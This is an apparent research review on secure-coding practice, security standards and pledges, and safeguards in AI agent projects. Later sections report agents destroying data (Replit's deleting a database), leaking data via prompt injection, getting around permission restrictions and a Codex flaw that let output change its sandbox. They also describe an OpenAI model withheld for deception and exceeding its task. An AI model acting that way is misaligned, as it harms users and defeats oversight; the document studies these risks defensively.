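In the survey of 194 industrial developers, participants were less likely to agree that they had enough time to write secure code than that they had the skills or the freedom to do so. The average answer about time was close to neutral, and it was lowest among those with less than three years' experience. Most participants disagreed that it was acceptable to ignore guidelines to deliver faster. These answers are compatible, because developers who disapprove of ignoring guidelines can still lack the time to follow them.

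Assal and Chiasson's participants estimated that their teams spent an average of 19 per cent of their effort on security. The median was only 10 per cent, so a minority of teams with high figures pulled the average up. Among the reasons for neglecting security, its low priority ranked third, a shortage of people fifth, a lack of budget eighth and a lack of time only eighteenth. The higher-ranked reasons may still reflect a lack of time, since a team with too few people and other priorities will have little time for security.

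In the *DASP* interviews, 27 of 28 people talked about the effort needed to learn or apply security, and 23 about the priority their organisation gave it. The researchers found that developers notice the drawbacks of security, such as delays and extra work, more readily than the benefits. When a checklist prevents an attack, nobody can point to the attack that would have occurred.

Ryan and colleagues found that 260 of the 863 developers had experienced a breach in code they had written, and 259 reported one at their workplace. In almost half of the cases in each group, the breach had no effect on the priority of security or only a short-lived one. One respondent "wasn't allowed to take the time to prioritise" security after a breach. The question was about priorities, so the answers don't show whether the code became safer.

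Assal and Chiasson found a more lasting response. Of 43 participants who had experienced a security problem in their software, 79 per cent said it had increased their awareness and concern over the long term. The difference between the surveys is unlikely to be due to chance, but this one asked about concern and the other about priority. Giving security a higher priority means putting off other work, which becoming more concerned does not require.

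### Too little knowledge

Many developers know the names of common flaws but are less sure how to avoid them. Gasiba's team asked each participant about three serious types of weakness in their main programming language. Developers said they knew about the weakness in 71 per cent of the answers, but said they could write code without it in only half of the answers. In the 2025 analysis by Ryan's team, 65 per cent of developers reported a lot or a great deal of interest in security, but only 22 per cent claimed that much knowledge of it.

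More than 90 per cent of the same developers could pick SQL injection out of a list of possible security problems, and just as many knew that C++ was the language most likely to cause buffer overflows. These questions were deliberately basic, and recognising the term "SQL injection" is much easier than noticing that a particular query needs a parameter.

Developers may also not know that guidance for their work exists. One of the *DASP* interviewees, who developed embedded systems in Europe, didn't know whether there were security rules for that kind of software, although MISRA C, which applies to it, was already more than 20 years old.

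Many developers clearly know little about security, but it is harder to show that this causes them to neglect it. Developers who were more interested in security also claimed to know more about it, with a correlation of 0.46, and interest may well lead people to learn. Employers who don't care about security are also unlikely to pay for training. In the survey by Ryan's team, only 40 per cent of respondents said their workplace had offered them any training in secure coding.

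Gasiba's team wrote that 53.7 per cent of the developers in the workshop survey did not know secure coding guidelines, but the paper's table shows that 53.7 per cent agreed that they had the knowledge needed to write secure code. Only 13 per cent disagreed. The developers may have overestimated themselves, as the researchers believe, but their answers don't show that most of them lacked knowledge.

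### Long or vague guidance

Thirteen of the 28 people interviewed for *DASP* talked about the need for guidelines written for developers. Engineers often found security guidelines abstract and too complicated for the information they needed. One engineer at a telecommunications company complained about having to follow rules for web services on a private network with no internet connection.

The larger survey provides less support for this complaint. When Gasiba's team asked whether developers often found their organisation's guidelines difficult to understand, average answers ranged from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5 (mild disagreement to neutral), depending on experience. None of the 40 or so reasons for not using guidelines was that they were too long or vague. But developers who have never opened the guidelines can't judge their length, and more might find them confusing if more tried to use them.

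Eighteen of the interviewees said reminders such as checklists and dashboards were useful because security was not always on their minds. This fits with the code review experiment. More than half of the participants who answered Assal and Chiasson's question about strategies said they relied on a mental checklist of security issues. Such a list is short and suits the developer's own work, but it includes only the dangers the developer already knows about.

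### Too few tools that check the code

In Assal and Chiasson's survey, the second most common reason for neglecting security was not knowing about tools that could analyse code. Tools were less prominent in other studies. Eleven of the 28 *DASP* interviewees talked about building security tools into the development process, and six, all engineers, talked about making tools easier to use and more accurate. One had come to see such tools as unreliable because of false alarms. When Gasiba's team asked why nobody checked whether projects followed the guidelines, one person blamed a lack of automatic tools. Two others said they used analysis tools instead of guidelines.

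Surveys may understate the value of tools, since developers can't easily judge the effect of a warning they have never received. In the experiment by Gorski's team, most developers who received a warning improved their code. The lack of tools comes last among the five causes because few people cite it as a reason for ignoring guidance, but providing tools could still be one of the more effective remedies.

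### Small teams and lone developers

Large companies can hire a security specialist to read long documents and choose the relevant parts. In *The State of Secure Coding Practice*, Ryan, Stol and Roedig (2023) used the same survey to study people who usually can't rely on such help.

| Developers | Number in survey | Security tools available |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 23 | 29% |
| Working alone inside an organisation | 64 | 31% |
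| In a team, fewer than 50 staff | 234 | 32% |
| Outside any organisation | 67 | 38% |
| In a team, 50 to 199 staff | 129 | 45% |
| All valid respondents | 962 | 48% |

Automatic checks would probably help isolated developers most, but these developers were the least likely to have them. The figure for freelancers represents only six or seven people, so it is very uncertain. The groups of 64 and 234 people are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

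These developers were also less likely to have someone translate legal or industry rules into requirements for their software. Only 9 per cent of developers outside organisations said that someone did this, compared with 47 per cent in organisations with 50 to 199 staff. If developers work on security mainly because someone asks them to, voluntary guidance has to do more for this group than for any other, because often no manager, customer or auditor is asking.

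The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them, because the 12 activities in the survey came from a study of large organisations. A person working alone can't easily arrange a code review, and one respondent objected that some of the activities didn't suit an open-source project. Small organisations did best on one measure, with 71 per cent saying they could change their code quickly during an attack. Assal and Chiasson found no evidence that smaller companies devoted a smaller share of their effort to security. Lack of knowledge or tools, competing priorities and having no plan were slightly more common obstacles in companies with fewer than 500 employees.

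Security guidance is often written for large organisations. Ryan and colleagues cite a literature review in which Bender's team looked for development processes suited to app developers, small companies and open-source projects. The team found 15 papers on making software easy to use and none on security or privacy.

### People who build agents

Small teams and individuals also build many AI agents, and research on their reasons is only beginning. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey with in-depth interviews of people who had deployed agents. In both, security and privacy came second to the quality and correctness of the agent's output. This resembles the "focus on products, not security" that industrial developers reported in 2020. Users can see wrong answers in normal use, but an agent that is open to prompt injection can work perfectly until somebody attacks it.

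About 90 per cent of the agent systems took in information from databases and 66 per cent took in live input from users, so at least 55 per cent must have done both. This doesn't necessarily make them insecure, because the users may be trusted employees.

Some teams limited what their agents could do. Six allowed only read operations, three used sandboxes or simulated environments, and one put a layer of its own software between the agent and the live systems. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, which a read-only agent can't do. But a read-only agent may still disclose what it has read, which was the danger in EchoLeak. One team reported that agents could get around its restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

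These choices resemble OWASP's principle of least agency, but the teams can't have learned it from the finished agentic list, which came out in the same month as the study. They may have drawn on older security advice or feared what a faulty agent might do. An agent that misreads an instruction can cause damage without any attacker, so even a team that cares only about correct output has a reason to restrict it. Such a team has less reason to protect against leaks that only an attacker would cause.

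Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle for agents than for ordinary software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the ways to attack agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to understand. It also says developers often leave security to the language model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. This is the judgement of researchers who test such systems, not a survey result, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. A developer who believes the model or the user will handle security has little reason to open even a short, clear checklist.

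## What happened when guidance was required, pledged or used to block a release

Industrial developers who followed secure coding guidelines most often said they did so because security was a requirement. A requirement has little effect unless somebody can impose consequences for ignoring it. The best-documented cases differ widely in who could impose them and whether anyone checked for compliance.

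| Case | Who could impose a cost | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Card companies and banks | An assessor or the company itself |
| US federal attestation, withdrawn in 2026 | Federal agencies, as customers | The supplier itself |
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Government and other customers | A certification body, which tests systems only at the higher level |
| Secure by Design pledge, 2024 | Customers and the press, through bad publicity | No official body |
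| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Customers and the press, through bad publicity | No official body |
| OpenAI's release standard, 2026 | OpenAI's own management | OpenAI |

### Payment cards

A business that ignores PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) is more than 370 pages long and mostly concerns networks and procedures. Requirement 6.2.4, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.4 Software engineering techniques or other methods are defined and in use*, applies most directly to programmers. It requires developers of custom software to use techniques that prevent or mitigate common attacks, including SQL injection, buffer manipulation and attacks on weak cryptography.

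OWASP and SEI CERT have warned about the same flaws for years, but PCI DSS does not require anyone to follow their documents. According to WithPCI, its guidance on ranking vulnerabilities lets companies draw on sources such as the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology. The previous version, 3.2.1, told companies to keep up with current best coding practice and gave the OWASP Guide and CERT Secure Coding as examples.

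An example in a binding standard can strongly influence what companies do, because following it gives them an easy answer for their assessor. A security engineer told SC Media that companies need to test their web applications "with the OWASP standard". Stanford University IT's *Software development secure coding guidelines and training policy* requires developers who work on its payment services to follow professional guidelines, such as OWASP's code of ethics. They must also submit a training checklist every year as evidence that they know how to write secure code.

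The checks mostly cover people and documents. Developers must take refresher training in secure coding every year, and SC Media reports that version 4.0 added interviews to confirm that they received it and understand their responsibilities. Interviews are harder to fake than forms, but a developer who remembers the training can still write insecure code, such as a query built by concatenating strings.

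An effect on vulnerabilities would be hard to measure, since almost every company that accepts payment cards has to comply, which leaves no obvious comparison group. A researcher could instead compare code that handles cards with code that doesn't within the same company. The two kinds of code would differ in other ways, but often the same programmers would have written both.

### Selling software to the US government

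In 2020 attackers got into US government networks through an update to SolarWinds software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's attestation form for software suppliers to that attack and to smaller ones that exploited suppliers' poor development practices. Before using certain software, an agency had to obtain a form from the producer stating that the company followed secure development practices.

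This was a self-attestation, so the supplier checked itself. A company that refused to sign could still lose federal customers, and one that lied to the government ran a legal risk.

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the rule on 23 January 2026. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, wrote that the rule had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the form or require suppliers to list the components in their software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from one approach for everyone.

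The rule can fairly be called "unproven", but so can its withdrawal, because the memorandum contains no figures on what the form cost suppliers or whether their software improved. The new arrangement won't make this easy to find out, since a supplier usually sells the same product to agencies that keep the form and agencies that drop it.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that covers the security of an organisation's own computers, not the software it sells. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes five groups of controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself, a board member signs the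 answers and a certification body reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

Since 2014 the government has required certification for some central government contracts, notably those that involve personal information. Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Government contracts were the most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35 per cent of the first group. That group also said that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required certification. Anyone can read the scheme's guidance for free, but only 13 per cent of the organisations without a certificate had used it to improve their security.

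Insurance data come closest to measuring harm. Pye Tait cites a finding, based on claims in 2022, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Two years later, a UK government minister put the difference at 92 per cent in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the 92 per cent figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

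Both numbers are far larger than anything in the experiments with checklists, but they come from a comparison that nobody randomised. Organisations that seek a security certificate probably take more care to begin with. Pye Tait's respondents thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, and the evaluation itself suggests that they may be more inclined towards security than others. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose certified organisations would have made only half as many claims as the others even without the scheme. An observed reduction of 80 per cent then implies

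effect of the scheme = 1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 60 per cent

Selection could explain the whole gap only if it were extreme, with certified organisations five times less likely to claim for reasons unrelated to certification. That isn't impossible, since an uncertified organisation must have bought the policy deliberately, perhaps because it had been attacked before or expected to be. An organisation that received the insurance as a free extra may also forget it has it.

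The jump from 80 to 92 per cent is also a reason for caution. If the comparison group made 100 claims, a certified group of the same size would have made 20 under the first figure and 8 under the second. The controls did not become more than twice as good in two years, so the explanation is probably that the figures rest on few claims or that the comparison changed.

Pye Tait also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. That figure describes the effect of the controls once they are in place and does not show whether certification leads organisations to adopt them.

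The evidence on supply chains is weaker than the official account. In the same speech, the minister said that organisations which require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The minister may have had other data, but in the evaluation published that day, 8 per cent of users had noticed such a reduction and 57 per cent said it was too difficult to judge.

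Few eligible organisations have a certificate. The Record, a security news site, reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million held one in February 2024, or about 0.6 per cent. If the certified organisations were otherwise typical, even a 92 per cent reduction in their claims would lower the national total by about half a per cent.

### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked software companies to publicly pledge to improve their products within a year. The pledge had seven goals. Companies were to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and to reduce the use of default passwords. They were also to reduce whole classes of vulnerability, get customers to install more updates, publish a policy for people who report flaws, describe vulnerabilities in more detail, and give customers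 better records of intrusions.

Sixty-eight companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge on the first day, and 248 had signed after six months. In The Record's interview *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, a CISA adviser, said that about 15 had published concrete reports by then and that the results exceeded expectations. He said CISA did not want to both organise the pledge and judge it, so it planned to find a civil-society organisation to review progress. It would keep companies on the list even if they did nothing, so that missing reports would be visible.

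CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* states that the agency neither enforces nor verifies the pledge, and links to reports from ten companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 names, and the security vendor Bright Defense later counted 367 in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. The login company Okta is missing from the ten, although Okta (2025) published an update on all seven goals after its first year. This gap makes the planned sanction almost useless, because customers can't tell a company that did nothing from one that CISA's page left out.

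Some signatories reported changes to their products. Amazon's cloud division began to require multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts in July 2024, and said that since April nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled for the first time, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. Microsoft introduced a similar requirement for users of several cloud services in October. Fortinet, which sells security equipment, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that customers installed more patches as a result. Okta required multi-factor authentication in new access policies for its administrators' console. Cloudflare's *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes* describes new rules that block code containing injection flaws or exposed passwords and keys before it becomes part of a product.

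Most of these changes are secure defaults or automatic checks, so they protect customers who have never heard of the pledge. The pledge's contribution is harder to identify, because signing requires little of a company that already meets most of the goals. Amazon's security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals when it signed, and its count of new users starts a month before the pledge existed. Fortinet had already met many of the goals, and the security company Sophos already required multi-factor authentication of all users.

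Okta provides the best evidence that signing the pledge made a difference. Its security chief said that 91 per cent of customers' administrators already used multi-factor authentication, and that while making the commitment the company had found exceptions to its defaults that it meant to close. A deadline probably helped it finish that tedious work. None of these reports measures whether customers suffered fewer break-ins.

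### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, made a similar pledge to the White House, agreeing to eight voluntary commitments. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labeling AI-generated content. The companies also agreed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to get the model.

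Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

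The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which can't be right, because three companies scored 66.7 per cent and the remaining two could have scored at most 33.3, making the average at most 16.7.) The average score for rewarding people who report flaws was 34 per cent. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, but such descriptions also serve as advertising.

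A low score can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it didn't publish what it had done. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights. Some commitments also made little sense for several signatories, which mostly don't build models. Commitments that didn't apply to a company could also raise scores. Labelling of AI-generated images and sound averaged 92 per cent, partly because companies without such models passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that had them was 84 per cent.

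The study also has no baseline. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The seven companies that signed first scored higher than the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business. If so, the scores may mostly reflect what each company would have done anyway.

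They attribute much of the difficulty to vague wording and the lack of any way to monitor compliance. It is much easier to tell whether code breaks a CERT rule than whether a company has broken a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams".

### The box-ticking objection

Vought's complaint about the attestation form is common among people who have been through a security audit. A company that needs proof of compliance has a reason to spend money on the proof. An assessor sees policies, training records and a sample of systems, but an attacker looks for what the sample left out. On this view, a requirement can even do harm by diverting staff from problems that aren't on the form.

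Pye Tait's survey partly supports this. It included 53 organisations that were certified for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls, which are meant to be a basic minimum. ISO 27001 lets an organisation choose controls based on its own risk assessment, so an incomplete set doesn't always mean negligence. Still, it is odd for an organisation with the more elaborate certificate to lack controls such as prompt updates or a properly configured firewall.

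Breaches at certified companies are the most familiar part of the case. Assessors certified the American retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began copying card numbers from its tills and took roughly 40 million. Defenders of the standard reply that a certificate describes a company on the day of the assessment, and that companies fall out of compliance afterwards. Visa's head of risk said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach.

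That reply is weaker than it sounds. An investigator who arrives after a theft knows that something went wrong, and can nearly always find some item in a long standard that the company neglected. Companies that were never attacked don't receive the same scrutiny, so nobody knows how many of them would fail it. And if companies rarely stay compliant until the next attack, the annual certificate isn't worth much to customers.

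Single breaches don't show that the requirement fails, though, because the useful question is how often certified organisations are breached compared with others. The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials are the only evidence here that approximates this comparison, and they favour the requirement even after a generous allowance for differences between organisations that get certified and those that don't. Interviewees also told Pye Tait that certification had exposed weaknesses they didn't know about. Finding and fixing specific gaps is better evidence than confidence, since uncertified organisations were about as sure of their security as certified ones.

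The password experiments suggest why both sides have a point. When a client asked for secure storage, many more freelancers protected the passwords, but a good number used methods that were nearly worthless. A requirement usually gets people to act, but how well they do it depends much more on what the checker looks at. The two levels of Cyber Essentials would allow a direct test of this, because they use the same controls and differ only in whether an outsider tests the systems. If organisations with the Plus certificate made far fewer insurance claims than similar ones with the basic certificate, independent testing would be the likely reason.

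### A model that OpenAI withheld

For AI agents, the clearest case of a standard changing what a company shipped involves the company's own internal standard. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan over concerns raised in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

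The model had done badly in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to complete a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OWASP's agentic list describes much the same danger under "rogue agents", but there is no sign that OpenAI took its standard from that list.

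No law appears to have forced OpenAI's decision, which was presumably expensive. It differed from the other cases in two ways. OpenAI tested the model directly, while the PCI interviews and the federal form cover the people and procedures behind a product. And the people who set the standard for release worked for the company that could stop it, so they didn't have to persuade a customer or a regulator first.

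The standard may not be the only reason OpenAI held the model back. A coding agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have had commercial reasons. The company had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns and was publicly calling for slower AI development, so a release would have been embarrassing. It also launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay for customers was a matter of weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment before and during internal use, and adding further protections for public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

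Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold and judged the results. A company under more financial pressure could lower the threshold without telling anyone, and outsiders would learn only about the models it chose to hold back. The method also needs a large safety team, and a three-person start-up that builds a refund agent on someone else's model has nobody whose job is to block a release.

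### What could make an agent list binding

OWASP's agentic list is not binding, but customers, insurers, auditors or regulators could make it so. They would first have to turn its entries into requirements that an agent can pass or fail. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, has proposed measures that a tester could check: read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that carry only the user's own permissions, a control point between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse (Constantin 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

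AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a certification standard for AI agents that is tied to insurance. An insurer is a promising enforcer because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so it has a reason to check more than the paperwork. It can also influence small companies if their customers insist on insurance. But premiums are hard to set, because insurers normally base them on past claims and agents have hardly any. At first, insurers would have to rely on expert opinion about which dangers matter, much as OWASP's voters did, and following a wrong opinion would cost money.

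The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has far heavier penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty doesn't require anyone to follow a checklist, though it could eventually give OWASP more incident records to use when ranking risks.

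Companies may start preparing well before such rules take effect. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, the DAX. In 2023, 20 of them offered outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and by January 2025, 37 did. New EU rules were pending at the time, but the figures don't show that they caused the rise. Seven of the newcomers had only published a small file with contact details, which takes minutes to set up. Restricting what an agent can do is much more work and may make the agent less useful.

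The Act also has a gap for agents because, as Constantin points out, it governs products and not how customers deploy them. If a shop buys a well-built agent and gives it an administrator's password, the shop has made the dangerous decision. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, often results from this kind of decision.

The 2023 commitments lacked, among other things, anyone whose job was to check compliance. Outside auditors could do that, but companies normally choose and pay their auditors, and an audit can be no stricter than the standards it applies. If those standards included limits on what agents may do, a practitioner list would matter a great deal at every audited company. Audits of the largest AI companies would still not cover the thousands of businesses that build agents on those companies' models.

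A law can also hold a company to what it has published about itself. OpenAI (2026) has described how its safety practices meet the requirements of a California law on frontier AI and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In September, two weeks before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that this might break the California law. But the law is aimed at the most advanced models, so it can't hold a small firm to a claim that its agent follows OWASP's list.

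A customer's contract is probably the quickest way to make security guidance binding on most agent builders. The British government made Cyber Essentials compulsory for some of its suppliers with just a procurement rule, and a bank could demand Wilson's four measures from the next company that sells it an agent. The bank would also have to test for them more than once a year, because a new model or a single extra permission can suddenly change what the agent does.

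## What released AI agents contain and disclose

Researchers can check some of what developers say about security by reading a released agent's code or what its developer has published.

### Safeguards in 157 open-source projects

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. They searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and looked through curated lists. They included projects that at least 100 users had starred, that contained something a user could run or install, and that let a language model act, for example by running commands or editing files. Almost half of the projects were programming tools. The rest included personal assistants, research agents and agents that operate a web browser.

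Reviewers read each project's documentation, settings, code and tests, and labelled what they found. For example, they labelled a tool for running commands as a capability and an approval prompt in front of it as a safeguard. They had to base every label on something visible in the project's files. The researchers then counted how many projects with a given danger also had a given safeguard.

| Source of danger | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandboxing | Permission rules |
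|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several routes to similar actions | 152 | 142 (93%) | 106 (70%) | 101 (66%) |
| Running commands | 148 | 137 (93%) | 103 (70%) | 98 (66%) |
| Access to passwords and keys | 155 | 142 (92%) | 107 (69%) | 102 (66%) |
| Access to files | 153 | no figure | 107 (70%) | 101 (66%) |

Many developers of popular agents have included safeguards. Of the 152 projects in the first row, at least 96 must have had both an approval control and a sandbox.

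Dai and colleagues' approval column also includes login checks, such as a secret token that other programs must present before they can use an agent's interface. A token prevents unauthorised access but doesn't let anyone stop the agent's next action, so the share of projects in which a person can refuse a payment or a deletion may be well below 93 per cent. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) separates three forms of human oversight that developers use: approval that blocks an action until someone agrees, lists of allowed actions, and logs. Logs can help an investigator trace an action such as a file deletion, but only after the agent has taken it.

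The percentages in the table also hardly change from row to row. The shares would probably differ more if the reviewers had checked separately whether each sandbox restricted commands and whether it restricted file access. The counts probably show only that a project with the danger had a sandbox somewhere. This matters because agents often have several ways to do the same thing. A developer may require approval when the agent deletes a file with its file tool but forget that the agent can delete the same file with a command. Dai and colleagues describe such uneven coverage as the main weakness they saw. In one project, a caller could reach the computer's command line without logging in, and the reviewers found no sandbox behind it.

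### Tests, and the scarcity of tests for prompt injection

A project's tests are better evidence than its settings, because a good test fails when a safeguard stops working. Of the 157 projects, 137 (87.3 per cent) had conventional software tests and 95 (60.5 per cent) had tests of security or safety. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that forbidden websites stay blocked and that the agent doesn't receive the contents of password fields. About half of the projects had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour over a whole task.

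Only eight projects (5.1 per cent) had tests for prompt injection or other adversarial input. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among risks to language model applications, and ranks agent goal hijack, which often starts with prompt injection, first among risks to agentic applications. This is the widest gap in the study between OWASP's priorities and what developers do.

Some of the eight may not test what the label describes. One project's tests check that the program assembles its prompts in the right order and rejects file names with suspicious characters. These are sensible checks of ordinary code, but they don't show how the model responds to a hostile web page. However, 5.1 per cent could understate how much testing takes place. Tests with a live model cost money and can give different results each time, so some teams may run them outside the public repository. Others may rely on the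 model supplier's tests, which can't cover the tools these teams have added.

Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8 per cent of the affected projects lacked adversarial tests. That matches 44 of the 45 projects in which the reviewers saw a path from untrusted text to an action. If those are the affected projects, seven of the eight projects with adversarial tests fell outside this group. This is odd, because a developer has little reason to test for prompt injection in an agent that never reads untrusted text. The reviewers also found that 119 projects exposed a browser session to the agent, and web pages are an obvious source of untrusted text. The true number of projects open to prompt injection is therefore probably much higher than 45.

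The researchers used a language model to help find relevant files and verified the results by hand. They did not measure how often two independent reviewers would choose the same labels. Their sample leaves out commercial products with private code and small prototypes whose developers may have spent less time on security.

The most important limit is that a label records whether a safeguard is present, not whether it works. The study cites OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a project that runs commands under a sandbox policy. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a vulnerability in Codex, given an identifier in 2025, that let the agent's own output change the boundary of its sandbox. OpenAI had presumably fixed it before the reviewers looked, but the reviewers would have given the vulnerable version the same label.

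### What companies publish about 30 products

Outsiders can't inspect most commercial agents this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compiles public information on 30 products, 23 of them fully closed. To be included, an agent had to be general-purpose, available to anyone, and either the subject of a lot of public interest or made by a large or prominent developer. The 30 include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

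The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 products, including eight about safety and evaluation. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56 per cent. The share was 66 per cent for products that automate business tasks, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in only one.

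| Publicly documented | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 products had especially high autonomy, and that companies had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of all four also build the underlying model. Most of the other developers use another company's model, and that company's tests don't cover the tools, memory and permissions the developers add.

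Formal certificates were much easier to find. Twenty-five of the 30 products had a documented compliance standard, such as ISO 27001. Meeting such a standard is little evidence of what a company's agent will do after reading a malicious email. Companies probably advertise their certificates because corporate customers often ask for them.

### Not disclosing and not doing

Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero, but Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no evidence and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. They ran no experiments on the products. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

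A company may not publish its test results because it wants to keep its defences secret or sees no benefit in a public report. Companies with poor results have an even stronger reason not to publish. These cases look the same in the Index, and any estimate of how many products had third-party testing depends heavily on how often companies disclose it, which nobody knows. Three of the 30 products had documented tests. If companies disclose half of such tests, about six products had been tested, and if they disclose only one in five, about 15 had.

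The open-source study suggests that companies may have more safeguards than they disclose. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox for 30 per cent of products, while Dai and colleagues found one in the files of about 70 per cent of projects. The two samples differ too much for the gap to measure non-disclosure, but Codex, Browser Use and Google's Gemini CLI appear in both studies. For products like these, a researcher could compare the developers' statements about safeguards with the code to estimate roughly how much goes undisclosed.

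Openness can also make a product look worse. OWASP surveyed 53 agent projects in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that the five with the most published security advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities) were n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). Claude Code, second on this list, had the most complete safety information in the Index. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the number of advisories appeared to depend on how widely people used a project and how active its community was. The same reporting bias made well-run software packages look vulnerable in the Scorecard study.

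### Servers that give agents their tools

An agent's safety also depends on components that other people write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent connect to servers, which are programs that provide tools such as a database search. Twenty of the 30 products in the Index support the protocol, and thousands of developers have published servers for it.

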